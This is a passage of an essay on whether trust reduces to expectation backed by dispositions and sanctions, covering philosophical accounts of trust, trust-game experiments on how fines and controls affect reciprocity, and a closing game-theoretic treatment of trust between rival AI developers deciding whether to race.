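According to the conceptual claim, the café owner who counts her till trusts her cashier, because she expects him to be honest and knows he would lose his job if he weren't. Three objections to this claim apply to Dasgupta as much as to Hardin. They concern betrayal, monitoring, and whether the word "trust" would be useful if the claim were true.

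### Betrayal and disappointment

The philosopher Annette Baier points out in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that we can rely on people we no longer trust. For example, after someone poisons food on a shop's shelves, people who have nowhere else to buy food may count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They may then expect other customers not to poison the food, without trusting those customers. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's goodwill towards you, not on their fear, habits or motives unrelated to you.

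Her argument starts from what happens when the other person fails to do what you were counting on.

1. If A trusts B and he fails her without a good excuse, he betrays her or at least lets her down.
2. If A merely relies on B, his failure can only disappoint her.
3. If only the fear of a sanction keeps B in line, his failure can only disappoint her.

If all this is true, A does not trust a man whom only fear keeps honest, however sure of him she is.

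Baier illustrates mere reliance with Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours, according to legend, set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they might have been late and annoyed, but he would not have let them down, because he did not walk for their benefit.

This example is also a problem for the part of the reduction about dispositions. Kant's punctuality was a stable disposition, his neighbours knew about it, and they made plans before they could see whether he would appear. On Dasgupta's definition, they trusted him to appear. A defender of the reduction could count only dispositions to keep agreements, which would exclude Kant's walks. But then trust would depend not only on an expectation but also on whether B has agreed to anything.

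Each of Baier's premises is open to doubt. Broken trust is not always betrayal. If a neighbour forgets to water A's plants, "betrayal" is too strong a word. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that many relationships don't involve loyalty, and people in them can trust each other without being vulnerable to betrayal. *Betraying Trust* limits betrayal to cases in which A's trust did B an honour that he then had a duty to live up to. Baier can accept much of this, because she says "or at least let down," and letting someone down is different from disappointing her as an alarm clock might.

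People can also be betrayed by someone they do not trust. A woman who stopped trusting her husband years ago may still feel betrayed when she learns of his affair, and with good reason. The philosopher Katherine Hawley gives the example of Jesus, who knew that Judas would betray him and so could hardly have trusted him to be loyal. Betrayal may therefore depend on what two people owe each other rather than on whether one trusts the other. Trust could then be an ordinary belief about someone's conduct, which the truster revises when it proves false, while her hurt is a response to the damage to their relationship. The philosopher Zac Cogley complains that writers on trust have long used feelings of betrayal as a test for trust without examining betrayal itself.

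The premise about sanctions seems the weakest. Suppose the cashier empties the till and leaves the country. The owner had expected him to behave only because he would otherwise lose his job. Yet he had agreed to look after her money, and she has a complaint against him that she could never have against a clock. His agreement makes the theft a breach of faith, whatever her reason for expecting him to keep it. Baier could correctly answer that a burglar also wrongs the owner without betraying her, but the burglar had not agreed to anything.

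Baier thinks that trust can coexist with sanctions. She describes an old-fashioned husband who leaves the care of his children to his wife. The wife would lose her home and children if he found that she was working against him, but she also has some sympathy with his aims. He can still trust her, because he is not relying only on her fear. If he concludes that only fear keeps her to her duties, Baier says, his trust has become mere reliance on his power to threaten her. Baier also accepts that fear must play some part when we trust fellow citizens not to commit crimes.

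She argues that the difference matters in practice. When we trust people, we usually let them decide how to look after what we have given them. A husband who relies only on his wife's fear should take away nearly all her freedom to decide, because she could use it to thwart him unnoticed or to make herself harder to punish.

Keeping a promise is not always enough to earn trust. Baier imagines someone who has promised to help her move house and arrives on time, having left his suddenly sick mother to look after herself because he couldn't break a promise. Baier would accept no more promises from him. Yet if he had feared a large penalty for failing to turn up, he would have had a good reason to do the same. A defender of the reduction can say that we trust people to use sensible judgement, not just to turn up, but it would be hard to write a penalty for failing to use sensible judgement.

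### Checking up on people

Trusting people means accepting some vulnerability to them. The more A checks what B does and limits what he can do, the less vulnerable she is. So it seems that the more she monitors him, the less she trusts him. This is awkward for the reduction, because sanctions deter B only if someone can detect his cheating, so better evidence that sanctions will keep him honest leaves less room for trust.

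According to the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America's *The Moral Weight of Trust*, Baier held in a 1992 article that only someone with limited knowledge of others, and usually even less control over them, can trust them. On her view, an all-knowing and all-powerful God could not trust anyone.

The premise that trust involves vulnerability is hard to deny, although the vulnerability may be small. It is less clear that monitoring reduces trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it does only "after a certain threshold perhaps." A mother who phones the babysitter once during the evening may trust her completely and just want to know whether the baby is asleep.

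Suppose the café owner's insurer makes her put a camera over the till. Her cashier has worked for her for twenty years, and she would leave him alone with the money if the camera broke. She still trusts him, even though she no longer needs to. If she had bought the camera herself to watch him, we would suspect that she didn't trust him, but then her doubts would have led to the monitoring rather than resulted from it.

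So the objection seems to be about the need for trust more than its meaning. But it does show that "trust" can refer to two different quantities. In the formula *p* = *h* + (1 − *h*)*s*, *h* is the probability that B is honourable and *s* is the probability that sanctions would deter him if he were an opportunist.

| | *h* | *s* | *p* while the owner counts the till | *p* if she stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
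| Old employee | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| New employee | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.2 |

She expects the same conduct from both while she counts the money. Dasgupta would say that she trusts them equally, but most people would probably say that she trusts only the old employee. If most people are right, trust corresponds to *h*, not *p*. The conceptual claim is then wrong about sanctions but could still be right about dispositions, though Kant's walks show that it would have to specify which dispositions count.

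Some philosophers do make the absence of monitoring part of what trust means. Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, argues that when A trusts B, she relies on his commitment and gives up the right to check on him. He allows for degrees, so A may trust B over delivery dates while insisting on a contract about quality. But a widely used definition by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Cohen quotes, makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable "irrespective of" whether the trustor can monitor or control the other party. The owner with the compulsory camera fits this definition better than Cohen's, provided that she would still be willing to go without it. (Whether monitoring makes people behave worse is a question for experiments.)

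### Williamson's dilemma

In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, Williamson (1993) attacked the use of the word "trust" in economics. One of his examples, taken from Coleman, is a Norwegian shipowner who needed £200,000 to pay an Amsterdam shipyard for repairs. The shipowner telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, and a manager there agreed to lend him the money without a contract or any paperwork.

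Coleman said that the bank manager had trusted the shipowner, and then explained the loan as a bet. If the bank would lose £200,000 on a default but gain, say, £20,000 from interest and later business on repayment, it should lend when the probability of repayment is above 200/220, or about 0.91. Williamson accepted this explanation, but argued that calling the loan "trust" adds nothing and may mislead people into thinking that something other than calculation was involved. In his view, it was enough to say that the bank knew the shipowner and hoped to do more business with him.

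But if trust is calculated risk, the word "trust" should be redundant, because an economist who has described the risk has already described the trust. Similarly, a physicist can describe a gas by the average energy of its molecules without using the word "temperature", and the gas still has a temperature. So redundancy alone is not evidence against the conceptual claim that trust is calculated risk.

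Williamson's other charge, that calculative trust is a contradiction in terms, does conflict with the claim that trust can be reduced to known dispositions and credible sanctions. In Cohen's account of Williamson's argument, calculating people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, take worthwhile precautions, go ahead only if they expect to gain, and choose the most profitable partner. People who really trust don't monitor, tend to forgive or explain away bad results, and treat the relationship as all or nothing. Williamson thought that such trust existed, if at all, only among family, friends and lovers.

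Cohen replies that someone can trust without meeting all these conditions. A woman may trust her husband fully and still divorce him after his first affair. A man may trust his brother with everything except his car, because his brother drives carelessly. Forgiving someone and trusting them with everything or nothing seem to be features of close relationships, not of trust.

The legal scholar Richard Craswell (1993), in *On the Uses of "Trust"*, questioned Williamson's exception for close relationships. He argued that if friends always do what a calculating person would do, the calculative theory explains their behaviour more simply, and we can ignore any belief they have that they act out of affection. An outsider can model a friendship "as if" it were a series of calculations, even if the friends themselves perhaps ought not to see it that way.

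Craswell's argument is a good defence of a forecasting method, but it can't settle what trust is. Two people can behave identically for different reasons, as the two cashiers do while the owner counts the till, and the difference matters once she stops counting. Craswell also described a danger he called "spillover," in which people who calculate in most of their dealings may be unable to stop when they get home.

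Williamson replied in the same issue of the journal with *Calculated Trust, a Reply to Craswell's Comment on Williamson*, a title that seems to combine the words he had called contradictory. In his original article, he had given a moral reason for not combining them. If social scientists describe commerce in friendly language, only innocent people will believe it, and cynics will exploit those who do. He had also admitted that some people might be unable to stop calculating in their personal lives.

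The sociologist Lucien Karpik objects that Williamson confuses calculation with judgement. Calculation requires the parties to measure things the same way and observe the same facts. The manager at Hambros presumably had no default rates for borrowers like the Norwegian shipowner who telephoned about repairs, so he had to judge the caller's character. James (2014), in *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too*, similarly argues that people facing uncertainty can rely on others' moral dispositions, so trust and calculation are compatible.

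Cohen's own solution is to separate what trust is from why people trust. On his definition, A trusts B to do X when she relies on B's commitment to do it. This trust is not calculative, even if her reasons for it are entirely calculative. For example, a manufacturer may compare the records of five suppliers, choose the most profitable one, build some spare time into the schedule, and then rely on that supplier's word without a contract.

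Williamson could object that if the supplier's wish for profit is enough to ensure delivery, the manufacturer is relying on that wish and not on the supplier's commitment. Cohen answers that by giving up control, the manufacturer has made itself vulnerable to changes in the market. If the supplier's other reasons to deliver disappear, only its commitment is left. Observers may be unable to tell this case from a bet, so Cohen suggests looking for transactions without contracts or monitoring and then interviewing the participants about their reasons.

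His distinction also clarifies some of the language that remained in use after Williamson criticized it. *Calculative Trust and Interfirm Contracts*, a management study, calls trust calculative when it develops from an expectation of future gains, which describes the origin of the trust rather than its nature. But Cohen's distinction doesn't show that reliance backed by sanctions is trust. He shows that businesspeople can trust for self-interested reasons, and agrees with Williamson that someone who insists on a contract because it can force B to perform does not trust B in that respect.

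### What might distinguish trust from reliance

Anyone who holds that trust is more than an expectation has to say what else it involves. Two cases help to compare the answers. A confidence trickster tells a kind woman that he has lost his wallet, and counts on her to give him money for a train ticket. He relies on her goodwill, but most people would not say that he trusts her. A traveller asks a stranger for directions and follows them, and this does seem to be trust. A good account should separate the two cases. The reduction doesn't, at least if it counts every kind of disposition, since the trickster and the traveller both expect help because of what that kind of person is like.

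Baier's goodwill account has trouble with both cases. The trickster relies on the woman's goodwill, so on this account he seems to trust her. The traveller knows nothing about the stranger's feelings and may expect only common decency. Baier allows the goodwill to be minimal, but if it covers every decent motive, it no longer does much to identify a trustworthy person's motive.

The philosopher Karen Jones argues in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* that comparing intuitions won't settle whether you can trust someone by depending on his fear, because people's intuitions differ and nobody has a theory of whose to believe. She asks instead what we need the concept of trust for. Unlike a river that we control with embankments, a person can know that we are counting on him and treat this as a reason to act. So for Jones, a trustworthy person is competent and responds directly to the fact that someone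 is counting on him.

This fits the stranger who sees that the traveller is lost. It fits less well when a passenger falls asleep on a train and trusts the man opposite not to rob her, since he may simply never rob anyone. The trickster is a harder case, because he pretends to depend on his victim so that she will respond. Jones could say that the victim is responding to a need he invented, and that he could not tell her what he was really counting on her to do. Baier uses a similar test for whether trust is morally decent, asking whether what each person relies on in the other would survive if the other found out about it.

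Richard Holton defines trust by A's attitude rather than B's motive. A trusts B when A relies on B and is ready to feel betrayed if B fails. This readiness is part of treating B as a responsible person rather than an object to manage. The trickster would be disappointed if the woman walked away, but not betrayed, whereas a traveller might well resent a stranger who deliberately gave wrong directions. Holton's account therefore gives the right result in both cases, but it doesn't explain when a feeling of betrayal is justified. It also allows for trust in someone who faces sanctions, since the café owner could rely on the threat of dismissal and still be ready to feel betrayed.

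For Hawley, trust depends on whether B has a commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes her example of someone who always brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges the amount. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but if he eats everything one day, he owes her no apology, because he never undertook to feed her. The trickster's victim has made no commitment either, so the trickster doesn't trust her, though he might if she promised to bring the money tomorrow. The traveller trusts the stranger only if everyone has an unspoken commitment not to mislead people who ask for help.

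Hawley and Cohen both build trust on commitment, but they disagree about sanctions. For Cohen, relying on something that forces B to act is not trust. Hawley says that B's motive does not separate trust from reliance, so A could trust B to keep a promise even if B will keep it out of fear. Her view is therefore close to the reduction, but adds the condition that B has made a commitment to do X. *Demoralising Trust* defends an account in which this commitment need not be moral, partly because we often trust people without judging their moral qualities.

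In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of trust that we can have in objects as well as people. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped wondering whether it will hold, and someone who trusts an online calendar follows it without checking. On this view, Kant's neighbours could trust him as they trusted their clocks. The traveller trusts the stranger if she sets off without asking anyone else, but a careful trickster doesn't trust his victim, because he keeps watching for signs of doubt. Effective sanctions could produce this attitude, since a shopper who has forgotten the guards may trust the food completely. The café owner doesn't trust her cashier in this sense, because she still counts her till every evening.

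| Account | What trust involves | Does the trickster trust his victim? | Does the traveller trust the stranger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta | An expectation about B's conduct | Yes | Yes |
| Baier | Reliance on B's goodwill | Apparently | Only if decency counts as goodwill |
| Jones | B's response to being counted on | Unclear | Yes |
| Holton | Readiness to feel betrayed | No | Yes |
| Hawley | Reliance on B's commitment | Not unless she has promised | Only if decency counts as a commitment |
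| Nguyen | No longer questioning | Not while he watches her | Yes, if she doesn't check |

Some of these accounts count against the reduction more than others. Goodwill and responsiveness to being counted on are dispositions, so Dasgupta could include them among the reasons people behave well. Holton adds A's readiness to hold B responsible, and Hawley adds what B has undertaken to do. Neither of these is a disposition of B's or a sanction he faces. The theory can predict whether B will keep his word, but it doesn't explain why A would be entitled to complain if B broke it.

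### Trust that creates a reason to honour it

Jones's account raises another difficulty for a theory of trust as prediction. If B responds to being counted on, A's trust changes what he will do, so she can't simply work out how reliable he is and then decide whether to trust him. *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), by the philosopher Philip Pettit, offers an explanation that a defender of the reduction can use.

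When A openly relies on B, she shows him, and anyone watching, that she thinks well of him. Most people want others to think well of them, and B will lose A's good opinion if he lets her down. By trusting him, she gives him a new reason to behave well. The builder who could gain an extra 15 by cheating will do the work if he values the householder's good opinion at more than 15.

Suppose a customer thinks the probability that a builder will do good work is 0.6 if her opinion of him doesn't matter, and 0.8 if she shows that she trusts him. If paying in advance makes sense only when the probability is above 0.75, she should pay him in advance, although his earlier motives alone would not have justified it. Her decision can still meet Hardin's demand for evidence, because she may have good evidence that the builder cares what people think of him. The same mechanism could explain how lending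 a teenager the car might make him more responsible.

The wish for esteem is a disposition, and losing esteem is a sanction that A can impose just by changing her mind about B, so this account doesn't require a new kind of motive. The wish for esteem may also explain why heavy monitoring might backfire. If the householder demands a large deposit and inspects every beam, the builder may conclude that she already thinks badly of him and that he has little esteem to lose.

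But if A tells B that she is trusting him only because he craves approval, she is no longer showing him a good opinion, and he has less reason to live up to it. Her reliance would then fail Baier's test. The mechanism works better if she does think fairly well of him, or if he can't tell that she doesn't.

Neither the wish for esteem nor the fear of being shunned gives the builder a reason to replace rotten beams that nobody will see. He would have a reason if he responded directly to being counted on, as Jones describes, or if he wanted to deserve the householder's good opinion and not just have it. In the second case, though, he would already be honourable in Dasgupta's sense.

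## What experiments find about sanctions and trust

The explanatory claim says that people honour trust only because of their dispositions and the sanctions they face. If that is right, adding a sanction should not regularly make them behave worse. Economists and psychologists have tested this, mostly by having strangers play a trust game for small sums of money.

### Ten dollars and a stranger

In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) designed an investment game in which nobody can punish anybody. Two anonymous students each receive $10. The sender can pass any part of her $10 to the receiver, and the experimenters triple that amount. The receiver then decides how much to give back. They play only once, so selfish players would exchange nothing, as in the one-round game.

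EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an online summary of the experiment, reports that 30 of the 32 senders sent money and that the average amount sent was $5.16. Of the 28 receivers whose partners sent more than $1, 12 returned nothing or $1, and another 12 returned more than the sender had sent. On average, senders got back about 50 cents less than they had sent.

The twelve generous receivers faced no sanction and had no relationship to preserve, so neither punishment nor encapsulated interest explains what they did. Dasgupta can attribute it to a pro-social disposition, but he needs to say which one. They may have been responding to the sender's trust, or just willing to share with someone who had less.

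In 2004, the economist James Cox tried to separate these motives by comparing ordinary receivers with receivers who got the same money without any sender choosing to trust them. The second group returned less. When Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, the second group did not return significantly less. So being trusted may matter less to an anonymous receiver than Jones's and Pettit's accounts would suggest, although Pettit could reply that an anonymous receiver has little esteem to gain.

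Berg and colleagues also ran the game with 28 new pairs who first saw a report of how the earlier players had behaved. Senders sent about the same as before but this time gained $1.10 on average. Only six of 24 receivers returned $1 or less. The improvement was only weakly significant, but it suggests that what people do with a stranger's money depends partly on what they think others do.

*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined results from 162 versions of the game, with more than 23,000 participants. Hiding the players' choices from the experimenters had no significant effect, so receivers are probably not returning money just to impress whoever is watching. But receivers did return less when, for example, the experimenters multiplied the money by a smaller number or the same people played both roles. Johnson and Mislin's earlier analysis of 84 games, *Cultures of Kindness*, attributed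 about 30 per cent of the variation in trustworthiness to such differences in design. If design affects behaviour this much, what a receiver does in one version is limited evidence of how he will behave elsewhere.

*Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) quotes the economist Colin Camerer's conclusion that the average return to trusting strangers in these games is "around zero." A sender who follows Coleman's rule and cares only about her own average payoff therefore has little reason to send anything, yet most people send something.

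### A fine that backfired

Fehr and Rockenbach, in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (2003), added a sanction to the investment game. They recruited 238 students at the University of Bonn and gave each player ten units of money. The investor chose how much to send the trustee and how much to ask for in return. Some investors could attach a fine of four units, which the trustee would pay if he returned less than the investor had asked for. The trustee knew whether she had attached the fine or decided not to. These are the averages for the first 69 pairs.

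| | Pairs | Sent | Returned | Share of tripled amount returned | Investor's final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine available | 24 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 41% | 11.3 |
| Investor could fine but didn't | 15 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 48% | 13.8 |
| Investor imposed the fine | 30 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 30% | 9.2 |

Investors who imposed the fine ended up with less than the ten units they started with. Fehr and Rockenbach estimated that imposing the fine reduced returns by about 4.6 units, after controlling for how much investors sent and asked for.

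The effect depended on how much the investor asked for. Returning two thirds of the tripled amount leaves both players equally well off. When investors asked for no more than that, trustees returned 35 per cent under the fine and 43 per cent without it, a difference that was not significant. When investors asked for more, trustees returned 22 per cent under the fine and 60 per cent without it. Nearly half of the trustees who faced both a fine and a demand for more than two thirds returned nothing.

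The fine was too small to deter an opportunist. Investors who imposed it asked for about 14 units back on average, so a trustee who returned nothing kept those 14 units and paid a fine of only four. The reduction therefore predicts that opportunists would ignore the fine, but not that other trustees would return less because of it.

Investors who imposed the fine may have differed in other ways from those who didn't, so a safer comparison is between all 45 pairs who had a fine available and the 24 who had none. The average return works out at about 8.2 units among the 45, compared with 7.8 among the 24, so making a fine available did not reduce returns overall. Trustees seem to have rewarded investors who chose not to use the fine and returned less to those who did.

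Fehr and Rockenbach then showed these results to 50 new investors, and 34 of them still imposed the fine. Fehr and Rockenbach concluded that many people want to punish cheats even if it reduces their own earnings. A threat is more credible when the person making it would enjoy carrying it out, so this desire helps people who rely on threats.

### Minimum requirements and late parents

Unlike a small fine, which a trustee can simply pay, a rule that limits his choices is impossible to ignore. In the experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006), an agent chose how much work to do for a principal, who could first set a minimum. Most agents did less when the principal set one. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

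Whether setting a minimum benefited the principal depended on how high it was. Suppose an agent would give 20 units with no minimum, but only 12 if the principal set a minimum below 12. Compared with setting no minimum, the principal would receive 8 fewer units with a minimum of 5 and 5 more with a minimum of 25, even if the agent resented it.

Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 people and published the results in 2012. They again found that control had hidden costs, but these were smaller and usually did not outweigh its benefits.

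The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those six centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. It hardly changed at the other four.

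Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents began to treat lateness as a service they could buy. But they also consider an explanation that fits the reduction well. Before the fine, a parent who was often late did not know what the centre might do, and may have feared that it would refuse to keep the child. She learned from the fine that the worst consequence was ten shekels. On this account, the centres replaced a vague but frightening sanction with a small, definite one, and parents responded as opportunists would. This also explains why lateness stayed high, since parents had learned that the centre would do nothing worse.

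### When sanctions help or make no difference

*To support trust and trustworthiness* (Wuthisatian, Pingle and Nichols, 2017) used the same four-unit fine at the University of Nevada, Reno, and also let some senders type a message to the receiver. Each person played twice, giving 126 usable pairings. When the fine was the only option, senders who imposed it got back 7.0 units on average, and those who didn't got back 7.3. The difference was not significant, so the experiment did not reproduce the higher returns that senders in Bonn seemed to get by declining to use the fine. Receivers returned much more, 12.0 units, when senders could neither impose a fine nor send a message.

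Messages seemed to work better. When senders could write a message but not impose the fine, those who wrote got back 11.0 units, compared with 4.8 for those who didn't. When senders could do both, those who only wrote got back 11.4, and those who did both got back 6.7. Wuthisatian and colleagues conclude that the fine cancelled the benefit of the message. However, only seven of the senders who could do both wrote without imposing the fine, and they sent more money. Per unit sent, they got back 1.3 units, compared with 1.1 for senders who did both, a much smaller difference.

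Fehr and Rockenbach accept that sanctions can improve conduct. In experiments where members of a group contribute to a common fund, for example, people contribute more when others can punish those who contribute nothing. This punishment seems legitimate because the person who punishes pays for it and the whole group benefits, whereas a fine does not seem legitimate when an investor uses it to claim more than half of the gains.

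A sanction might also make people more willing to trust in the first place. *Why Trust Out-Groups?* reports a game in which investors could not see how much effort a trustee had made, so they could not be sure whether he had let them down. The experimenters formed two groups and required the members of only one to share and exchange things. Being able to punish made investors more trusting only if they were in the non-sharing group and the trustee was from the other group. For investors in the sharing group, it made no difference which group the trustee came from.

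Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, varied trust and sanctions separately in a much larger experiment with 629 people, most of them students in Zurich. In each market, seven principals hired from a pool of ten agents, usually for fifteen rounds. An agent who accepted a job could choose any level of effort from 1 to 9, and no contract could force him to choose a high one. Choosing 9 instead of 1 cost him 15 but raised the principal's expected revenue from 19 to 91.

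Under weak enforcement, principals could break their wage promises too, and neither side could recognise people from earlier rounds. Under medium enforcement, wage promises were binding. Under strong enforcement, principals could also recognise agents they had hired before, so they could offer high wages to those who had done well and drop the rest. The researchers influenced the principals' trust by showing them real results from an earlier session, in which agents had responded either well or badly to high wages.

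With weak enforcement, trust made no difference. Principals paid the promised wage in only about one deal in eight, and average effort was 2.6 when they started out trusting and 2.5 when they didn't. With medium enforcement, trusting principals offered higher wages and got more effort, but the advantage faded as they learned that high wages were not profitable on average. With strong enforcement, the advantage was large and lasted almost to the end of the game.

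Better enforcement did little to help principals who started out distrustful, because they offered low wages and so never found out which agents would have repaid high ones. But when Bartling and colleagues let distrustful principals see every agent's performance, enforcement was strong enough to make up for the lack of trust.

The agents came from the same pool of people and knew nothing about what the principals had seen. Two markets could therefore have the same rules and similar people but very different conduct, as in Dasgupta's two villages. A defender of the reduction can still explain each agent's conduct by his disposition to repay good wages and his hope of another job. But she also has to mention the principals' beliefs to explain why wages were good in one market and poor in the other.

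### Small stakes and students

In Bonn, a unit was worth about 26 euro cents, so the fine cost a trustee about one euro. In Reno, the fine was eight dollars. If a disposition is like a threshold, the gain above which a person will betray trust, these games measure how many people resist temptations of a few euros or dollars. They can't show how many would resist taking the price of a roof, and Dasgupta would expect fewer.

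Most of the players were students, who may be less trustworthy than other people, since *Trust games* found that student receivers returned less. But other groups are not always more trustworthy. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2017), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, ran a trust experiment with people who do small paid tasks online. First movers were still trusting, but second movers did not reciprocate as they had in the original experiment. The proportion of honest receivers in any of these games is therefore an unreliable estimate of *h*, the probability that a builder is honourable.

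The day-care study observed ordinary parents who did not know they were in an experiment, but it covered only ten centres in one city.

### Why a sanction might make people behave worse

The formula *p* = *h* + (1 − *h*)*s* treats *h* as fixed, but these experiments suggest that a sanction can lower *h*, which economists call crowding out. Suppose *h* is 0.5, and a weak sanction would deter an opportunist with probability 0.2. The sanction raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 if *h* stays the same, but reduces *p* to 0.44 if *h* falls to 0.3. A sanction that would deter an opportunist with probability 0.9 makes *p* at least 0.9 regardless of *h*. This may be why the clearest failures involve small fines and low minimums.

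*h* might fall for several reasons. The sanction might displace a good motive, so that a parent who used to be punctual out of consideration for the teachers now thinks only about the money. B might take the sanction as a sign that A distrusts him, and resent it. Or it might lead him to see the situation as a purchase rather than a favour.

The agents who complained of distrust support the second explanation. So does a study by Madan Pillutla, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan, which *Normal Acts of Irrational Trust* (Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan, 2005) describes. When a sender in an investment game sent her whole stake, receivers saw it as a clear sign of trust, but when she sent only part, they saw it as a sign that she did not trust them. Senders did best by sending everything and second best by sending nothing. This complicates the advice to pay a builder in instalments, because he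 may feel insulted and do worse work.

In experiments where chance decided whether a trustee faced a fine, trustees reacted in much the same way as when the investor decided. They usually returned what she asked for if it was small compared with the fine, and returned nothing if it was large. If distrust were the whole explanation, a fine imposed by chance should have done no harm. The results suggest that the fine made trustees compare costs, whoever was responsible for it, which fits the first and third explanations better than the second. The day-care results also fit the third explanation, but they fit a simpler one too, that parents learned how little lateness would cost them.

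These results are compatible with the explanatory claim if dispositions can be conditional. Fehr and Rockenbach attribute them to "strong reciprocity," a willingness to reward fair treatment and punish unfair treatment even at a personal loss and with no later benefit. Researchers can look for this tendency in other games before they see how someone reacts to a fine, so it is not just a name for that reaction. But if dispositions are conditional, A can't estimate B's disposition and the sanctions he faces separately and then combine them. She also has to know how his reaction to a threat depends on who makes it and what it is for.

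### Trust and assurance

Sanctions also affect what the trustor learns. In *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002), Malhotra and Murnighan let some pairs make binding contracts and others make non-binding ones, then took the contracts away. People who had used binding contracts tended to think that their partners had cooperated because of the contract, and trusted them less once it was gone. People who had used non-binding contracts were more likely to credit their partners for the cooperation.

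They had good reason to draw different conclusions, because conduct under an effective sanction reveals little about character. People seem to learn from conduct when it is informative. *Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game*, which combines 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants, finds that how often a partner reciprocates has by far the largest effect on how much people come to trust him.

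Yamagishi called A's expectation of good conduct assurance when it rests on the incentives B faces, and trust when it rests on B's character and intentions. The café owner has assurance about the new cashier, whose till she counts, and trust in the old one. In the formula, assurance depends on *s* and trust on *h*.

Yamagishi thought that people who live mostly within stable relationships, as he believed many Japanese did, have plenty of assurance but little practice in trusting strangers. Bohnet, Herrmann and colleagues (2012), in *The Elasticity of Trust*, make a related argument about Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where they say clans prevent betrayal by watching their members and expelling the disloyal. They asked people in the Emirates and the United States what fraction of various groups they would trust. In the Emirates, the fraction was 42 per cent lower for foreigners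 than for compatriots, compared with 9 per cent lower in the United States. The researchers warn that Americans may have been more reluctant to admit distrusting outsiders.

### The added cost of being betrayed

The economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser asked people how likely a good outcome would have to be for them to take a risk. In some cases another player would decide the outcome, and in others a chance device would. The possible payoffs were the same, but people demanded better odds when another player would decide. They seemed to dislike being betrayed, apart from losing money, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser called this betrayal aversion.

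Betrayal aversion concerns why people give or withhold trust, not why they honour it, so it doesn't count against the explanatory claim. But it changes the calculation A should make. Suppose the householder would pay 10 to avoid being cheated, on top of the 30 she stands to lose. With a gain of 10, Coleman's rule raises the probability of good work she needs from 0.75 (30/40) to 0.8 (40/50).

It also limits what compensation can do. If a court would repay the whole 30, a householder who cared only about money could hire any builder who had some chance of doing the work. One who also minded being cheated would still need at least a 0.5 probability that he would do it. Bohnet and colleagues add that compensation may affect the builder too. If he is honest partly because he doesn't want to leave her much worse off than himself, he has less reason not to cheat when he knows she will be compensated.

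## Trust between rival AI developers

When two companies are building similar AI models, each could test its models for longer or delay a release until it has better safeguards, but its rival could use the time to get ahead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that such companies may all take less care than any of them would like. Most discussion of trust between AI developers starts from their account, which they wrote while working at OpenAI. They credit Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman with an earlier warning about a "race to the bottom", in which one developer cuts spending on safety to move faster and the others follow.

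Rival AI developers have to trust each other. In the case of the householder and the builder, only the householder had to trust the other party, because she paid first.

### Why careful developers might race

Suppose developer A would like to be careful, provided that developer B is careful too. These are A's payoffs.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 10 | −10 |
| A races | 6 | 0 |

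Racing alone is worth less to A than both companies being careful, because A's managers don't want to release a dangerous model and an accident would hurt the whole industry. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 20*p* − 10 to A and racing is worth 6*p*. A should be careful only if *p* is above about 0.71. Below that, A races, although it would prefer both companies to be careful.

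If A is an opportunist, racing while B is careful might be worth 15 to it instead of 6. A then gains 5 by racing if B is careful and avoids losing 10 if B races, so it races whatever it expects B to do. More trust helps only if A would match B's restraint. B can't easily tell which kind of developer A is, since a well-meaning company that distrusts its rivals races just as an opportunist does.

Having more rivals makes this harder. If A has four rivals, and any one of them racing would leave A with −10, A must be about 92 per cent sure that each will not race.

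Askell and colleagues define trust as confidence that others will cooperate, which is close to the definition given by Dasgupta, whose *Trust as a Commodity* they cite. They name four other factors that favour cooperation, each of which lowers the confidence a developer needs in order to cooperate.

| Factor | Example of a change in A's payoffs | Confidence A needs in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.71 |
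| Shared upside | Being careful together is worth 16, not 10 | 0.50 |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs 3, not 10 | 0.43 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone is worth 0, not 6 | 0.50 |
| Shared downside | Racing together is worth −6, not 0 | 0.50 |

If B's payoffs change in the same way, B is also more likely to be careful, and A has more reason to expect that. Askell and colleagues conclude that trust and incentives depend on each other, and that trust between companies can spiral upwards or downwards.

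Their argument assumes that the first company to develop a system gains at least a moderate advantage. They accept that this may be false, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and often do better. They also treat cooperation as all or nothing. Real companies can be more or less careful, can unintentionally take too little care, and may disagree about whether anyone has broken an agreement.

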